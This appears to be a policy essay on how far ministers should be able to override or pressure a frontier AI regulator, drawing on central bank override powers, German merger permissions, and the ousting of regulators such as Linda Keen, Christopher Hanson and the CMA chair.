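Central bank laws contain some of the most detailed rules on overriding an independent body. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Georgetown Law Journal, 2020) describes four UK Treasury powers to direct the Bank of England, which show how Parliament has gradually narrowed ministers' control.

The oldest power dates from 1946, when the government nationalised the Bank of England. The Treasury may give the Bank any directions it thinks necessary in the public interest after consulting the Governor, and need not publish them. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor (finance minister) at the time, said he expected most directions to be public but wanted to allow for secrecy in war or serious international tension. In 2011 George Osborne, then Chancellor, said no previous Chancellor had used the power. Alistair Darling had considered using it as Chancellor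 during the 2007–08 financial crisis. Officials told him that it might be legal, but he feared that a public row with the Governor would be disastrous.

Parliament has since removed two areas from the Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England: monetary policy in 1998 and, from 2017, the supervision of individual banks and insurers. An AI regulator would also make decisions about particular companies, so it would need something close to the second exclusion.

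For monetary policy, Parliament substituted a narrower reserve power, set out in section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998). The Treasury must first consult the Governor and be satisfied that directions are "required in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". It then makes a formal order, which can take effect at once, and lays it before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. While it is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives for monetary policy do not apply, so obeying ministers does not breach the Bank's duty to keep prices stable.

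The 28 days exclude any period when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House takes a break of more than four days. If a 40-day summer recess began the day after the Treasury made an order, the order could last 68 days without a vote. The three-month limit has no such exclusion, so it keeps running during a recess. The section doesn't expressly prevent the Treasury from making a new order when the old one expires, a gap that an AI statute could close.

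Parliament did not define "extreme economic circumstances". During the debates, MPs asked the responsible minister which major economic events of the previous 25 years would have qualified. She thought the pound's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in 1992 would not have, but the Gulf War's effect on oil supplies might have. MPs considering an AI bill could similarly ask whether the Fable 5 jailbreak or a rival state's release of a stronger model would justify an instruction. The answers might deter a later minister from interpreting the ground too broadly. Courts may provide less protection, because the test is whether the Treasury is satisfied that the ground is met and, according to *Executive Override of Central Banks*, judges are likely to be slow to substitute their own view.

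After the financial crisis, Parliament added a power to direct the Bank when public money is at risk. The main form of this power applies only if the Bank has notified the Treasury of a material risk to public funds and the Treasury is satisfied that a direction is necessary to deal with a serious threat to financial stability. A committee of MPs wanted the Chancellor to be able to give any direction once these conditions were met. The Bank argued for a fixed list of permitted directions, and Parliament agreed. The list includes emergency lending and the handling of failing banks.

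An AI statute could adopt both limits. The minister could use the power only after the regulator had reported a severe danger, and could choose only from listed measures, such as delaying a release or disabling one function. Requiring a report first would stop ministers from inventing an emergency. But ministers who learned of a danger before the regulator did would have to wait for its report, and a regulator that disliked interference might delay reporting. Some people suspected the Bank of similar delays, and the 2012 Act now requires it to notify the Treasury immediately.

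The remaining power lets the Treasury stop financial regulators from breaching the UK's international obligations, or make them carry out those obligations. If a regulator refuses, the Treasury can ask the High Court for an injunction, which would probably make the dispute public. A similar power would be useful in AI if governments agreed common limits on dangerous models, because the UK government would be responsible for keeping the agreement even if the regulator made the decisions.

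### Australia and Canada

Australia's procedure requires both sides to put their arguments in writing. Under the current Reserve Bank Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), the Treasurer and the relevant board of the bank must first try to resolve a disagreement about whether a policy is best for the people of Australia. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement. The Treasurer may then recommend that the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice, determine the policy by order. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility, and must lay the order and both sides' statements before Parliament within 15 sitting days. The Act doesn't require a parliamentary vote on the order or set an expiry date for it.

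The same Act gives members of the Monetary Policy Board "complete discretion" and, subject to its other provisions, frees them from direction by anyone, including the government. The Treasurer can therefore publicly replace the board's policy but can't tell a member how to vote. An AI statute could likewise let ministers change the regulator's decision only after the regulator had reached it independently.

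Australia nearly abolished the power to override its central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA). An independent review recommended removing it, and a member of the review panel, Gordon de Brouwer, argued in The Canberra Times' *RBA rate calls still face potential parliament veto* that Parliament could still intervene by passing a law. AAP's *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay* reported that two former heads of the bank, Ian Macfarlane and Bernie Fraser, and a former treasurer, Peter Costello, wanted to keep the power. The Australian Greens called it "an essential democratic safeguard". In November 2024 the government agreed to keep it, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) changed only the rule on keeping ministers informed.

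No Australian government has used the override, but there has still been political pressure to use it. According to AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, the Greens called during negotiations for the government to use it to force interest rate cuts. *Executive Override of Central Banks* found that UK MPs often demanded that the Treasury use its broad 1946 power, but put far less pressure on it to use its narrower powers. In 1953 an MP wanted the Treasury to make the Bank of England produce banknotes with the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. If ministers could release any AI model they chose, they could expect developers to lobby them whenever the regulator held a model.

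Canada's procedure is shorter. Under section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act (Justice Canada, *Government Directive*), the minister must consult the Governor and get cabinet approval before giving the bank a written directive on monetary policy. The directive must be in specific terms and apply for a specified period. A vague directive could leave the bank guessing what ministers wanted, and ministers could later blame it for guessing wrong. The government must publish the directive immediately and lay it before Parliament within 15 days.

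#### Why an unused power can matter

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann showed that a government can do better if it can override its central bank at some loss to itself than if it cannot override the bank at all. The loss includes embarrassment and lost trust, and the government will override the bank only if it expects to gain more than it loses. If the loss is close to zero, it will do so constantly, and if the loss is infinite, the result is the same as a full ban on overrides. In between, the bank decides ordinary questions freely, but in an extreme situation it gives ministers just enough of what they want to avoid an override.

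Ministers find it harder to override a regulator if they must publish the override, put it to a vote or formally accept responsibility for it. Lohmann's model also implies that the power to override can influence decisions without ever being used. An AI regulator that expected ministers to allow an AI system's release anyway might clear it to avoid a fight, and outsiders would see only an apparently independent decision. Publishing the technical assessment before the final decision would make such a concession harder to hide.

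### German merger permission and the UK's 2022 plan

Section 42 of Germany's competition act lets the economics minister permit a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has prohibited. The companies must apply, and the minister must find that benefits to the whole economy outweigh the harm to competition, or that an overriding public interest justifies the merger. The minister must first obtain an opinion from the Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, but need not follow it. The minister can't use this power to block a merger that the Cartel Office has cleared.

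This division makes some sense because the Cartel Office considers competition, while the minister considers benefits that the office has no authority to weigh, such as jobs. The office's finding stays on the record, so the public can see what ministers are giving up. A frontier AI regulator with a single duty to prevent catastrophe would likewise be unable to weigh a model's value to medicine or defence.

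Edeka's purchase of shops from Kaiser's Tengelmann, another supermarket group, shows how a ministerial override can go wrong. In 2015 the Cartel Office prohibited Edeka from buying about 450 of Tengelmann's shops, and the Monopolies Commission advised the minister, Sigmar Gabriel, not to permit the deal. In March 2016 he permitted it anyway, with conditions to protect jobs, and the Commission's chairman resigned in protest. Rivals challenged the permission in court, and that July the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended it, partly because Gabriel's private talks with the merging companies gave an appearance of bias. He denied acting improperly. The deal went ahead only after the rivals dropped their challenges, and one of them, Rewe, received some of the shops.

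The court could intervene because there was a formal decision, with reasons, that competitors could challenge. But the companies ended the dispute with a private settlement, which may not have served shoppers. With so few AI developers, it is easy to imagine a similar bargain in which one developer drops its challenge to a rival's release in return for a favourable decision on its own model.

In 2022 the UK government planned a broader power over financial regulation, which would have let the Treasury make regulators create, change or withdraw rules on matters of significant public interest. The power covered rules rather than individual cases, but some financial rules affect only a few firms. The Bank of England and other critics warned that it would weaken the regulators' independence and damage London's reputation. The government dropped the plan that November. The Act Parliament passed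 in 2023 instead lets the Treasury require regulators to review their rules, but not dictate the result.

### The terms of an override

The powers differ in ways that matter more than whether a statute calls them directions, orders or permissions.

| Power | Grounds | Who else takes part | Publication and Parliament | Expiry | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to the ONR in one case | Exceptional national security circumstances | Nobody, under section 92 | Copy to Parliament, or a notice that a secret direction exists | None stated | Stricter or looser |
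| Reserve power over the Bank of England | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Governor consulted | Order laid; both Houses must approve within 28 days | Three months at most | Either way |
| Australian override | Disagreement about the public's advantage | Board gives a written statement; Governor-General makes the order | Order and both statements laid; no vote | None stated | Either way |
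| Canadian directive | Disagreement about monetary policy | Governor consulted; cabinet approves | Published at once and laid; no vote | As the directive specifies | Either way |
| German merger permission | Economic benefits or overriding public interest | Monopolies Commission advises | Reasoned decision, open to challenge in court | None; the merger is lasting | Looser only |

A written order is useful because it records what ministers wanted and when, but it does little good if nobody outside government can read it. Expiry dates and parliamentary approval work best together, because an expiry date ends an instruction even if MPs avoid the issue, and a vote can end a bad one sooner. How much court review helps depends heavily on the ground, since a judge can decide whether a minister consulted the right people but would find it much harder to decide whether a policy was in the public interest.

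None of these five powers is limited to making a decision stricter. That is unsurprising for central banks, because the cautious choice is sometimes a higher interest rate and sometimes a lower one. When a regulator decides whether a dangerous product can be released, the stricter decision is more clearly the cautious one.

### Tighten-only powers

Under a tighten-only power, ministers could make the regulator's decision about an individual model stricter but not more lenient. They could delay a release that the regulator would allow, or require an additional safeguard, but they could not allow the release of a model that the regulator had held back.

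The main reason to let ministers tighten the regulator's decisions but not loosen them is that a wrongful release can be harder to undo than a wrongful delay. A minister who delays a safe model for a month loses the developer a month of sales and makes its users wait. But if a minister releases a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the harm may be irreversible, especially if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A tighten-only power would also stop ministers from overruling the regulator to allow a release, which may be the option they find most tempting once a company has finished an expensive model.

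It would not protect developers from favouritism, though, because a minister could still delay one company's model to help a rival or extract a concession. Arbitrary delays would also give developers less reason to invest in safety. In the earlier example, safety work that cost a developer 1 saved it 5 on average by removing a 50% chance of a block that would cost 10.

If ministers also block nine in ten of the models that the regulator clears, regardless of safety, an unsafe model's chance of being blocked becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, and a safe model's becomes 90%. Safety work then lowers the chance by only five points, which is worth 0.5 to the developer, so the developer skips it. The incentive would be just as weak if ministers instead reversed nine in ten of the regulator's blocks. A tighten-only power preserves the incentive to do safety work only if ministers use it in response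 to real evidence of danger.

Stricter decisions can also be more dangerous. If a model helps hospitals find and fix flaws in their software, delaying its release leaves them exposed for longer. And it is not always obvious which decision is stricter. Suppose the regulator would allow a general release with strong safeguards, while the minister wants a release with weaker safeguards to 50 approved organisations. Fewer people would have the model, but each could do more with it. The Act should therefore let ministers add restrictions to the regulator's decision but not replace one restriction with another. If they later lift their restriction, the regulator's decision should apply again, including any restrictions the regulator has added in the meantime.

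### Four designs and three test cases

The table compares four possible designs. Under the full ban, ministers can send the regulator evidence, but the regulator decides. A two-way power lets ministers tighten or loosen a decision in writing, but they must publish their reasons. Under the court-order design, they must first persuade a judge that the statutory grounds for either change exist.

| Case | Full ban | Tighten-only | Two-way with publication | Court order |
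|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence suggests holding a model that the regulator would clear | Works if the regulator can see the intelligence | Minister can hold the model | Minister can hold it, but full publication may expose the source | Judge can examine the evidence in private |
| Ministers want a held model released because a rival state is ahead | Ministers need a new Act | Ministers need a new Act | Minister can release it over the regulator's published objection | Judge must consider a largely political claim |
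| A model in wide use must go offline within hours | Depends on the regulator's emergency powers | Minister can act if the regulator does not | Minister can act, with reasons to follow | Probably too slow if approval must come first |

#### Secret intelligence

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group has found a way to use a new model against water systems. The regulator's tests did not reveal the problem, and publishing the evidence would endanger the agency's source. Under a full ban on individual instructions, ministers could still show the intelligence to regulator staff with security clearance, who might well agree to hold back the model. That would be the best outcome, because people who understand the model could check whether the group's method would work. This is harder when a foreign government has supplied the intelligence on condition that only a few people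 see it.

A power only to tighten restrictions covers this gap, but it also gives ministers an excuse to delay a disfavoured company's model, since few people could check their security claims. A judge could test those claims. The developer could not see the evidence, but a lawyer with security clearance could challenge it on the developer's behalf, as UK courts already allow in some security cases. Judges tend to defer to ministers on security, so this check would probably catch invented threats more often than exaggerated ones.

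The hold should be brief, perhaps 14 days, and the minister should have to give the regulator as much of the intelligence as possible during that time. If the regulator can reproduce the attack, it can take over the hold under its ordinary powers.

#### A rival state is ahead

Suppose the regulator has kept a model off the market because its risk exceeds the legal limit, and a rival state has released a stronger one. Ministers fear that the country will lose military and economic power if the regulator keeps blocking the model.

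This is the strongest case for a two-way power, because the regulator has no special expertise in weighing the danger of a model against the danger of falling behind. Australia's procedure would suit this case fairly well. The regulator would publish its finding that the model was too dangerous, and ministers would publish their reasons for releasing it and accept responsibility. Voters could then see which risk their government had chosen to take.

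A rival's lead is a weak ground for an emergency power, however. A rival may be ahead in some respect for years, so ministers could use the same argument for almost every model. A general release also may not help against a rival, because the rival's experts could use the model and might learn from its answers. If the aim is military, ministers could ask the regulator to approve limited use on secure government computers, which would pose less risk than selling the model to everyone. The case for general release is stronger if the developer needs the revenue to build its next model, but public funding could meet that need too.

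Ministers without a two-way power could still ask Parliament for a special Act, as de Brouwer suggested for interest rates. The UK Parliament can pass urgent legislation within days, a delay that would seldom matter in a competition between states. Having to persuade a majority would also discourage ministers from making weak claims. In a country whose legislature often deadlocks, a ban on loosening would be much harder to override, and therefore riskier to enact.

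#### A shutdown within hours

Suppose attackers are using a model that millions of people rely on, and each hour of delay exposes more computers. Under a full ban on instructions, the regulator could still respond quickly if it had the power to suspend a service at once and always had someone on duty with the authority to sign the order. It could not respond quickly if the Act required its whole board to meet first, or if its only qualified staff were unavailable.

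Ministers could act as a backup when the regulator isn't responding. They should be able to order the developer directly, because going through the regulator would waste time. The order could lapse after 72 hours unless the regulator adopted it or a judge extended it. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would be riskier, since the judge might need hours just to understand the technical evidence.

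Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely. A sudden shutdown could interrupt hospitals and emergency services, so the minister should have to consider narrower measures first, such as disabling one function or blocking the accounts involved. The developer can often tell which of these would work. Requiring the minister to consult its emergency team, even for ten minutes, would add little delay and might prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

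These cases favour a ban on instructing the regulator, combined with a temporary power for ministers to tighten restrictions, but not loosen them, in their own name. This combination is weakest in the second case, because it relies on Parliament to act when the regulator's caution is dangerous. A legislature that doubted it could act quickly enough could let ministers loosen restrictions too, but should then require a vote before a release takes effect, since a vote 28 days later could not recall published weights.

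### Secret instructions and delayed publication

Ministers may need to keep their evidence secret, but they rarely need to hide that they have acted. Under section 92 of the Energy Act 2013, for example, if publishing a direction to the ONR about a particular case would harm national security, the minister can withhold the text but must give Parliament a memorandum stating that the direction exists and giving its date.

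This is better than the complete secrecy possible under the 1946 power over the Bank of England, but it reveals very little. A minister could give ten directions that all favoured the same operator, and Parliament would learn only the number. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI developers' records of their own decisions. A developer could withhold information from the public summary only for a stated reason and period, and classification could conceal a record's content but never its existence. The same rule could apply to ministers' directions.

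There are so few developers that even the date of an instruction may reveal which company it concerns, especially if it falls in the week of an expected release. That would not be a good reason to hide the instruction. When ministers suspend a model already in use, its customers notice immediately, and only the reasons can stay secret. Delays to unreleased models need especially short limits, because the developer and a few officials may be the only people who know about a delay, and ministers could continue it for months without any public pressure to justify it.

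A secret instruction to approve a model should never be lawful. Hospitals, companies and other governments may rely on the regulator's approval as evidence that its experts think the model is safe. If ministers had secretly ordered the approval, those users would unknowingly be taking a risk. A secret order to drop one of the regulator's tests would mislead them in the same way.

For secret delays and suspensions, the minister could send the full order and evidence to a judge and a security-cleared parliamentary committee on the day of signing. Within a week, the government would publish the date, the legal ground, the type of restriction and when it would end. After six months it would publish the rest, except passages that the judge agreed would still endanger a source or help an attacker. The judge would need to review those passages regularly, because officials have little reason to declassify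 a document that might embarrass them.

The Act should also forbid ministers from making the regulator present a minister's decision as its own. Staff may have to keep the evidence secret, but they should always be free to say that they did not make the decision. Otherwise, developers and the public would have reason to wonder which of the regulator's other findings had come from a minister.

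## Control through appointments, dismissal, money and reporting

Ministers who are barred from telling a regulator how to decide a case can still choose who decides it, force out a head they dislike, and limit its budget for tests and staff. These powers work more slowly than an instruction. A statute cannot abolish them all, because somebody has to fill the posts and approve the spending, but it can restrict how ministers use them.

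### Removing the head

Officials without removal protection serve "at pleasure", so the government can dismiss them whenever it chooses. Since 2008, governments in Canada, the United States and the UK have each ousted a senior regulator before the end of their term. Two of the three regulators had removal protection.

#### Linda Keen and the Chalk River reactor

In November 2007, a routine shutdown of a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, revealed that two cooling pumps lacked the emergency power supply that the reactor's licence required. The reactor made more than half the world's medical isotopes, according to Physics World's *Canada replaces nuclear-safety chief* (2008). Doctors use these radioactive materials to diagnose and treat disease, so a long closure threatened patients in many countries.

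The Federal Court of Canada's *Linda Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) sets out what happened next. The state-owned operator, AECL, proposed restarting with only one pump connected. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, whose president was Linda Keen, replied that this would need a change to the licence, and therefore safety evidence and a hearing, which it offered to speed up. On Saturday 8 December the Minister of Natural Resources, Gary Lunn, asked Keen to convene a hearing immediately to approve a restart. She said she was still waiting for AECL's application, and the next day AECL promised the information for 13 December.

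Under the nuclear Act, the cabinet could issue only "directives of general application on broad policy matters", so on 10 December it directed the Commission to take into account the health of Canadians who depended on isotopes, without naming a reactor. Keen received the directive at 11am on 11 December. That afternoon the government introduced a bill to let the reactor run for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps, and it became law on 12 December.

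Parliament had settled the case, but Lunn still wanted to remove Keen. On 27 December he wrote that events had cast doubt on her judgement, partly because the Commission had not changed its approach after the directive. The Commission had received the directive only hours before the bill. Keen replied that he had not alleged personal misconduct, and asked for an independent review. On 15 January 2008 the cabinet ended her presidency but kept her as an ordinary full-time member on about the same salary. Michael Binder, a senior civil servant, replaced her as president. CTV News reported that she resigned as a member in September, writing that officials and applicants would constantly suspect her decisions of bias.

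Lunn's complaint had some basis. The Commission could amend a licence on its own initiative, so Keen could have begun a hearing before AECL applied, though she would have had little safety evidence to present.

In April 2009 Justice Roger Hughes ruled for the government. Under the Act, members served "during good behaviour", but it did not mention the president's tenure, and in Canadian law public officials serve at pleasure unless a text states otherwise. Keen was therefore entitled only to notice and a chance to respond, and she had received both. The order dismissing her stated that the cabinet had carefully considered her reply, and the judge held that a court could not question that statement. He added that the government's procedure would have been clearly unfair if the presidency had the same protection as membership.

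The case therefore depended on a phrase that Parliament had left out of the Act. The omission mattered because the president directs the staff and decides which members hear each case. A frontier AI statute should expressly protect the chair's post as well as the chair's seat on the board.

#### Christopher Hanson and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

By statute, the President can remove a member of the five-member US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025 the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member, that his position was "terminated effective immediately", without giving a cause. A White House spokeswoman later gave a policy reason that is not among the statutory grounds. She said that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President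 Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

Before Trump dismissed Hanson, no president had fired a commissioner since the NRC's creation in 1975 (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020, and Hanson's latest term ran to 2029. Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had signed orders intended to speed up nuclear power. Yet the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay them. Investors need a reactor's licence to remain valid through several presidencies, and a licence may look less secure if the commission that issued it fears the White House.

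The NRC continued with four members. That summer the Senate confirmed the NRC's chair, David Wright, for another term. Commissioner Annie Caputo's departure the same summer reduced the commission to three, the minimum it needs to make decisions. By early 2026 the Senate had confirmed two more of Trump's nominees, and he had made one of them, Ho Nieh, chair. One NRC term ends each June, so without the two early departures Trump would not have filled a third seat and gained a majority until mid-2027. The Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter has since weakened protection against removal at such agencies.

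#### The chair of the UK competition authority

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers and anti-competitive behaviour. Under Schedule 4 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, a minister may remove its chair only for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out the chair's duties. In January 2025 its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left less than halfway through a five-year term. The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reports that ministers felt the CMA had not convinced them it was focused enough on growth, and that they wanted to send a signal to investors. Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests".

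The minister Justin Madders told the House of Commons the next day that Bokkerink "did not get sacked; he resigned". Later in the same exchange he said "we have decided that new leadership is needed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Global Legal Post's *CMA's problems 'greater than one man'* reported that the business secretary had asked Bokkerink to step down.

Because Bokkerink resigned, ministers never had to show that a statutory ground for dismissal applied. A disagreement about growth would probably not have been one. But a chair who refuses to resign must work with ministers who set the chair's pay, appoint the rest of the board and influence the budget. The Act also lets the Secretary of State compensate a departing member in "special circumstances", which could help persuade a reluctant chair to leave.

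The opposition's business spokesman, Andrew Griffith, asked whether ministers had targeted the wrong person, since the chair was part-time and did not make day-to-day decisions. Independent panels decided the most serious merger cases. Madders said this would not change, but ministers later proposed abolishing the panels. *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes a historically low rate of intervention in mergers since Bokkerink left. The government also gave the CMA a new growth-focused policy steer, however, so the change of chair may explain only part of the low rate.

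An AI statute could make a forced resignation harder to disguise by delaying any resignation by the chair for 30 days, so that a parliamentary committee can question the chair and the minister about the reasons. It could also require the minister to persuade an independent tribunal that there is a statutory ground for a dismissal. The grounds should include serious incompetence, because a regulator of dangerous technology cannot wait years for a bad chair's term to end. The statute should expressly exclude disagreement with the government's policy as a ground.

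### Choosing a successor

After removing a head, ministers can gain as much from an interim appointment as from a permanent one. The government made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, interim chair of the CMA for up to 18 months. MPs did not hold a formal hearing on his suitability for the permanent post until 24 February 2026, when he had been doing the job for 13 months. The Business and Trade Committee reported two days later, and ministers confirmed him for five years the next day.

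Canada's nuclear Act handles vacancies better, because it lets the Commission's members choose one of their own to act as president when the office is empty. The acting president needs the cabinet's approval only to serve for more than 90 days. An AI regulator's board could likewise choose its acting chair, so ministers would gain less by creating a vacancy.

In Britain, a selection panel normally tells the minister which candidates are fit for a senior public post, and the minister chooses among them. This should exclude unqualified friends of the government, but ministers can still influence the pool of candidates through the job description. Gurr told MPs that the CMA post called for experience of big business in international digital markets, so any likely candidate would have dealt with regulators from the industry side. An advertisement for the head of an AI regulator could favour people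 from AI laboratories by asking for "experience of developing frontier models", or people from intelligence agencies by asking for "experience of national security".

The committee found Gurr competent and independent, but raised concerns about the hiring process and recommended several safeguards, according to MLex. Its verdict did not bind ministers, whereas the US Senate can block a president's nominee. That power gives legislators real influence, but a deadlock can leave the post empty, which suits a government that wants a weak regulator. Letting an acting chair chosen by the board stay on until the legislature approves a nominee would reduce the government's incentive to prolong a deadlock.

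#### Terms that overlap

Staggered terms stop a government from replacing a whole board at once. How soon it can appoint a majority depends on the size of the board and the length of its terms. On a five-member board with one vacancy a year, it reaches a majority in its third year. On a nine-member board with staggered nine-year terms, a government in office for four years would fill only four seats. But a board of nine would be slow in an emergency, and a country might struggle to find nine people who understand frontier models and have no stake in a developer.

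Staggering also fails if too many terms end together. In 2025, 11 of the 33 members of the CMA's merger panel were due to leave, so the department that appoints them could replace a third of the panel in one year. The members had little reason to please ministers, because they can serve for up to eight years and may return afterwards only to finish a case they have already begun. The chair's shorter term, however, is renewable.

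#### Ties to the industry

Gurr's nine years at Amazon worried MPs because the CMA might investigate the company's market power. He told the committee that he had sold his Amazon shares when he became interim chair, and he has reportedly since recused himself from deciding whether to open such an investigation.

Withdrawing from a few cases works at the CMA because it covers the whole economy, but it would work badly at a regulator overseeing four or five developers. If the chair used to work at developer A and still had friends there, staying out of A's cases would not remove the conflict, because delaying B's model also helps A. The chair would have to withdraw from almost every case. A frontier AI statute should therefore require the chair and board members to sell any shares in developers, and in developers' main investors and chip suppliers, before they start. It should also bar anyone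 who has worked for a developer in the previous two or three years from chairing the board. Recent employees could still join the technical staff, where their knowledge is most useful and others can check their work.

### Money

Ministers who cut a regulator's budget after a decision they dislike can usually offer an innocent explanation, since they cut many budgets. The usual alternative is to fund the regulator by charging the companies it oversees, but this has its own risks.

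| Source of money | Main danger | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Annual government budget | Ministers can cut it soon after an unwelcome decision | The regulator sends its own estimate to Parliament, alongside the ministers' figure |
| Government settlement for several years | Costs may outgrow it | A reserve, or a formula linked to the number of models |
| Annual levy on developers | One or two companies may supply most of the money | Parliament sets the total, and the treasury covers missed payments |
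| Fee for each review | The regulator needs companies to keep submitting models | Fees go to the treasury and do not affect the regulator's budget |

A multi-year funding settlement protects a regulator from reprisals in annual budgets, but in frontier AI it could quickly become inadequate. If the cost of testing rose by 50% a year, a flat budget that paid for all the necessary tests in its first year would pay for only 44% of them in its third (1 ÷ 1.5²). The regulator would then have to ask ministers for more money, which would give them back the influence the settlement was meant to remove.

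A levy makes the regulator depend on the companies it regulates. Suppose the regulator needs £120 million a year and charges four developers in proportion to their revenue. Developer A, with half the revenue, pays £60 million, and B, with 30%, pays £36 million. If A threatens to stop selling its models in the country, half the budget is at risk. The regulator could divide the whole cost among the remaining three, but B's bill would double to £72 million, giving B good reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. With hundreds of payers, as in financial regulation, the loss of any one has little effect on the budget. An AI regulator with a year's spending in reserve could resist A's threat without facing an immediate shortfall.

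Politicians can still control a regulator's budget when industry funds it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides each year how much the commission may spend.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, responds to plans for an industry-funded standards body. It compares AI companies paying for their own evaluation with banks paying the agencies that rated their products before the 2008 financial crisis, in which those ratings lost public trust. Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only money from outside the industry to decide what counts as safe. They also want agreements in which companies commit to both several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw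 either. A regulator with statutory powers could improve on this by making both payment and access legal duties.

Funding standards and testing separately has a practical limit. If developers pay for the testing equipment, they may build tools that measure some dangers well and others badly. The regulator would need enough public money to design its own tests, particularly for risks that no developer wants to find.

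### Pay and recruitment

The CMA received new powers over digital markets without enough staff to use them. It had planned for 200 people to enforce the new rules. By early 2026 it had 62, 16% fewer than when the rules took effect in January 2025, according to Macfarlanes. At Gurr's hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, blamed a budgeting error for a wider 10% cut in staff and said that only about a quarter of employees wanted to stay for the next three years. Ministers had not caused the error, but an understaffed regulator is less able to resist pressure from them.

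The 2013 Act also requires the CMA to get a minister's approval for its staff numbers and conditions of service. A similar rule could severely hamper an AI regulator's hiring, because developers can make an offer within days and pay far more than a civil service salary. A statute could instead cap total pay and let the regulator decide how many people to hire and what to offer them, so that it could choose, for example, 40 excellent engineers over 100 ordinary officials.

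Higher pay will not close the gap with the laboratories. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships that oblige graduates to work in public service, and rules that make evaluation a long-term career rather than a step towards a job at a developer. A two-year ban on joining a regulated company after leaving the regulator would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter applicants, because specialists in frontier models have few other employers to choose from. The regulator could pay departing staff part of their salary during the ban. The expense per person would be high, but small compared with the harm from a biased decision.

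### The discretion of supervisory staff

Most of a regulator's decisions never reach its board. Wills describes supervisors who can offer a company informal guidance, require it to change a practice, delay a product or begin formal enforcement. Companies that are open with their supervisors can expect lighter treatment, which encourages them to share what they know. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability. Wills would therefore allow supervision only where it could achieve a goal that no other form of regulation can, and where that goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets this test.

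Political pressure can also influence how supervisors use this discretion. If everyone knows that a minister dislikes developer A, a supervisor who hopes for promotion may ask A for more documents, read its tests more sceptically and take longer to reply. Each request might be reasonable by itself, and nobody would have given an instruction. A company that the minister has praised could likewise receive lighter scrutiny. A ban on ministerial orders would not prevent either problem, and A would have no formal decision to challenge in court.

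Removing the discretion would be a mistake, because fixed rules would miss dangers that their writers hadn't foreseen. The regulator can limit misuse of that discretion in other ways. Supervisors can put the same questions to every developer at the same time, so that differences in treatment show up, and can rotate between companies every few years. A second team can review a sample of their files. If supervisors sent one developer 300 requests in a year and its closest rival 40, the regulator's board should have to explain why. There might be a good reason, such as a serious accident.

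Informal requests should also be easy to turn into formal ones. A company that receives "advice" to postpone a release could have the right to a written decision within five working days of asking for one. The regulator would then have to order the delay and give reasons, or confirm that the company was free to go ahead. Companies would probably use this right sparingly, since they have to deal with the same supervisors again.

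### Answering for decisions

A parliamentary committee can ask a regulator why it cleared a model, and criticise the answer, without deciding any case itself. If it demands that the regulator clear a particular model, it is acting like a minister giving an instruction. MPs can easily blur this difference. When they discussed Bokkerink's departure, one complained that the CMA had taken far too long over a merger of two mobile phone companies, and another wanted the CMA to help the merger along because his constituents had poor reception. MPs can reasonably raise such concerns, but a committee should wait until a case is closed before it questions the officials who decided it.

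Gurr similarly told the committee that government and Parliament set the framework and hold the CMA to account, while independent experts decide individual cases. He said there had been no interference in individual decisions in his first year. This may well be true, but ministers had chosen him because they expected him to share their view of growth, so they had less reason to interfere.

#### Reports and audits

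Committees need a benchmark for judging a regulator's performance. The CMA must publish a draft annual plan, consult the public on it and lay it before Parliament, and at the end of the year it must report how far it met its objectives. An AI regulator should also report how its predictions compared with what happened. If it had cleared 40 models and given each a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to a serious cyberattack that year, it would have expected about 0.4 attacks. One attack would be weak evidence that its estimates were wrong, but four would suggest they were far too low.

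Public auditors can examine how a regulator spends its money and whether it does the work it reports. In Britain the National Audit Office may not question the merits of policy objectives, so its audits are fairly unlikely to threaten a regulator's independence. For example, it could check ten randomly chosen release decisions to confirm that staff had run every test in the file, but it could not rule on whether the risk limit was too strict.

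#### Judicial review and appeals on the merits

In a judicial review, a judge asks whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable body could reach. In an appeal on the merits, a tribunal asks whether the regulator's decision was right, and may substitute its own decision. UK competition law uses both. The Competition Appeal Tribunal hears merits appeals against fines for cartels but applies judicial review standards to merger decisions.

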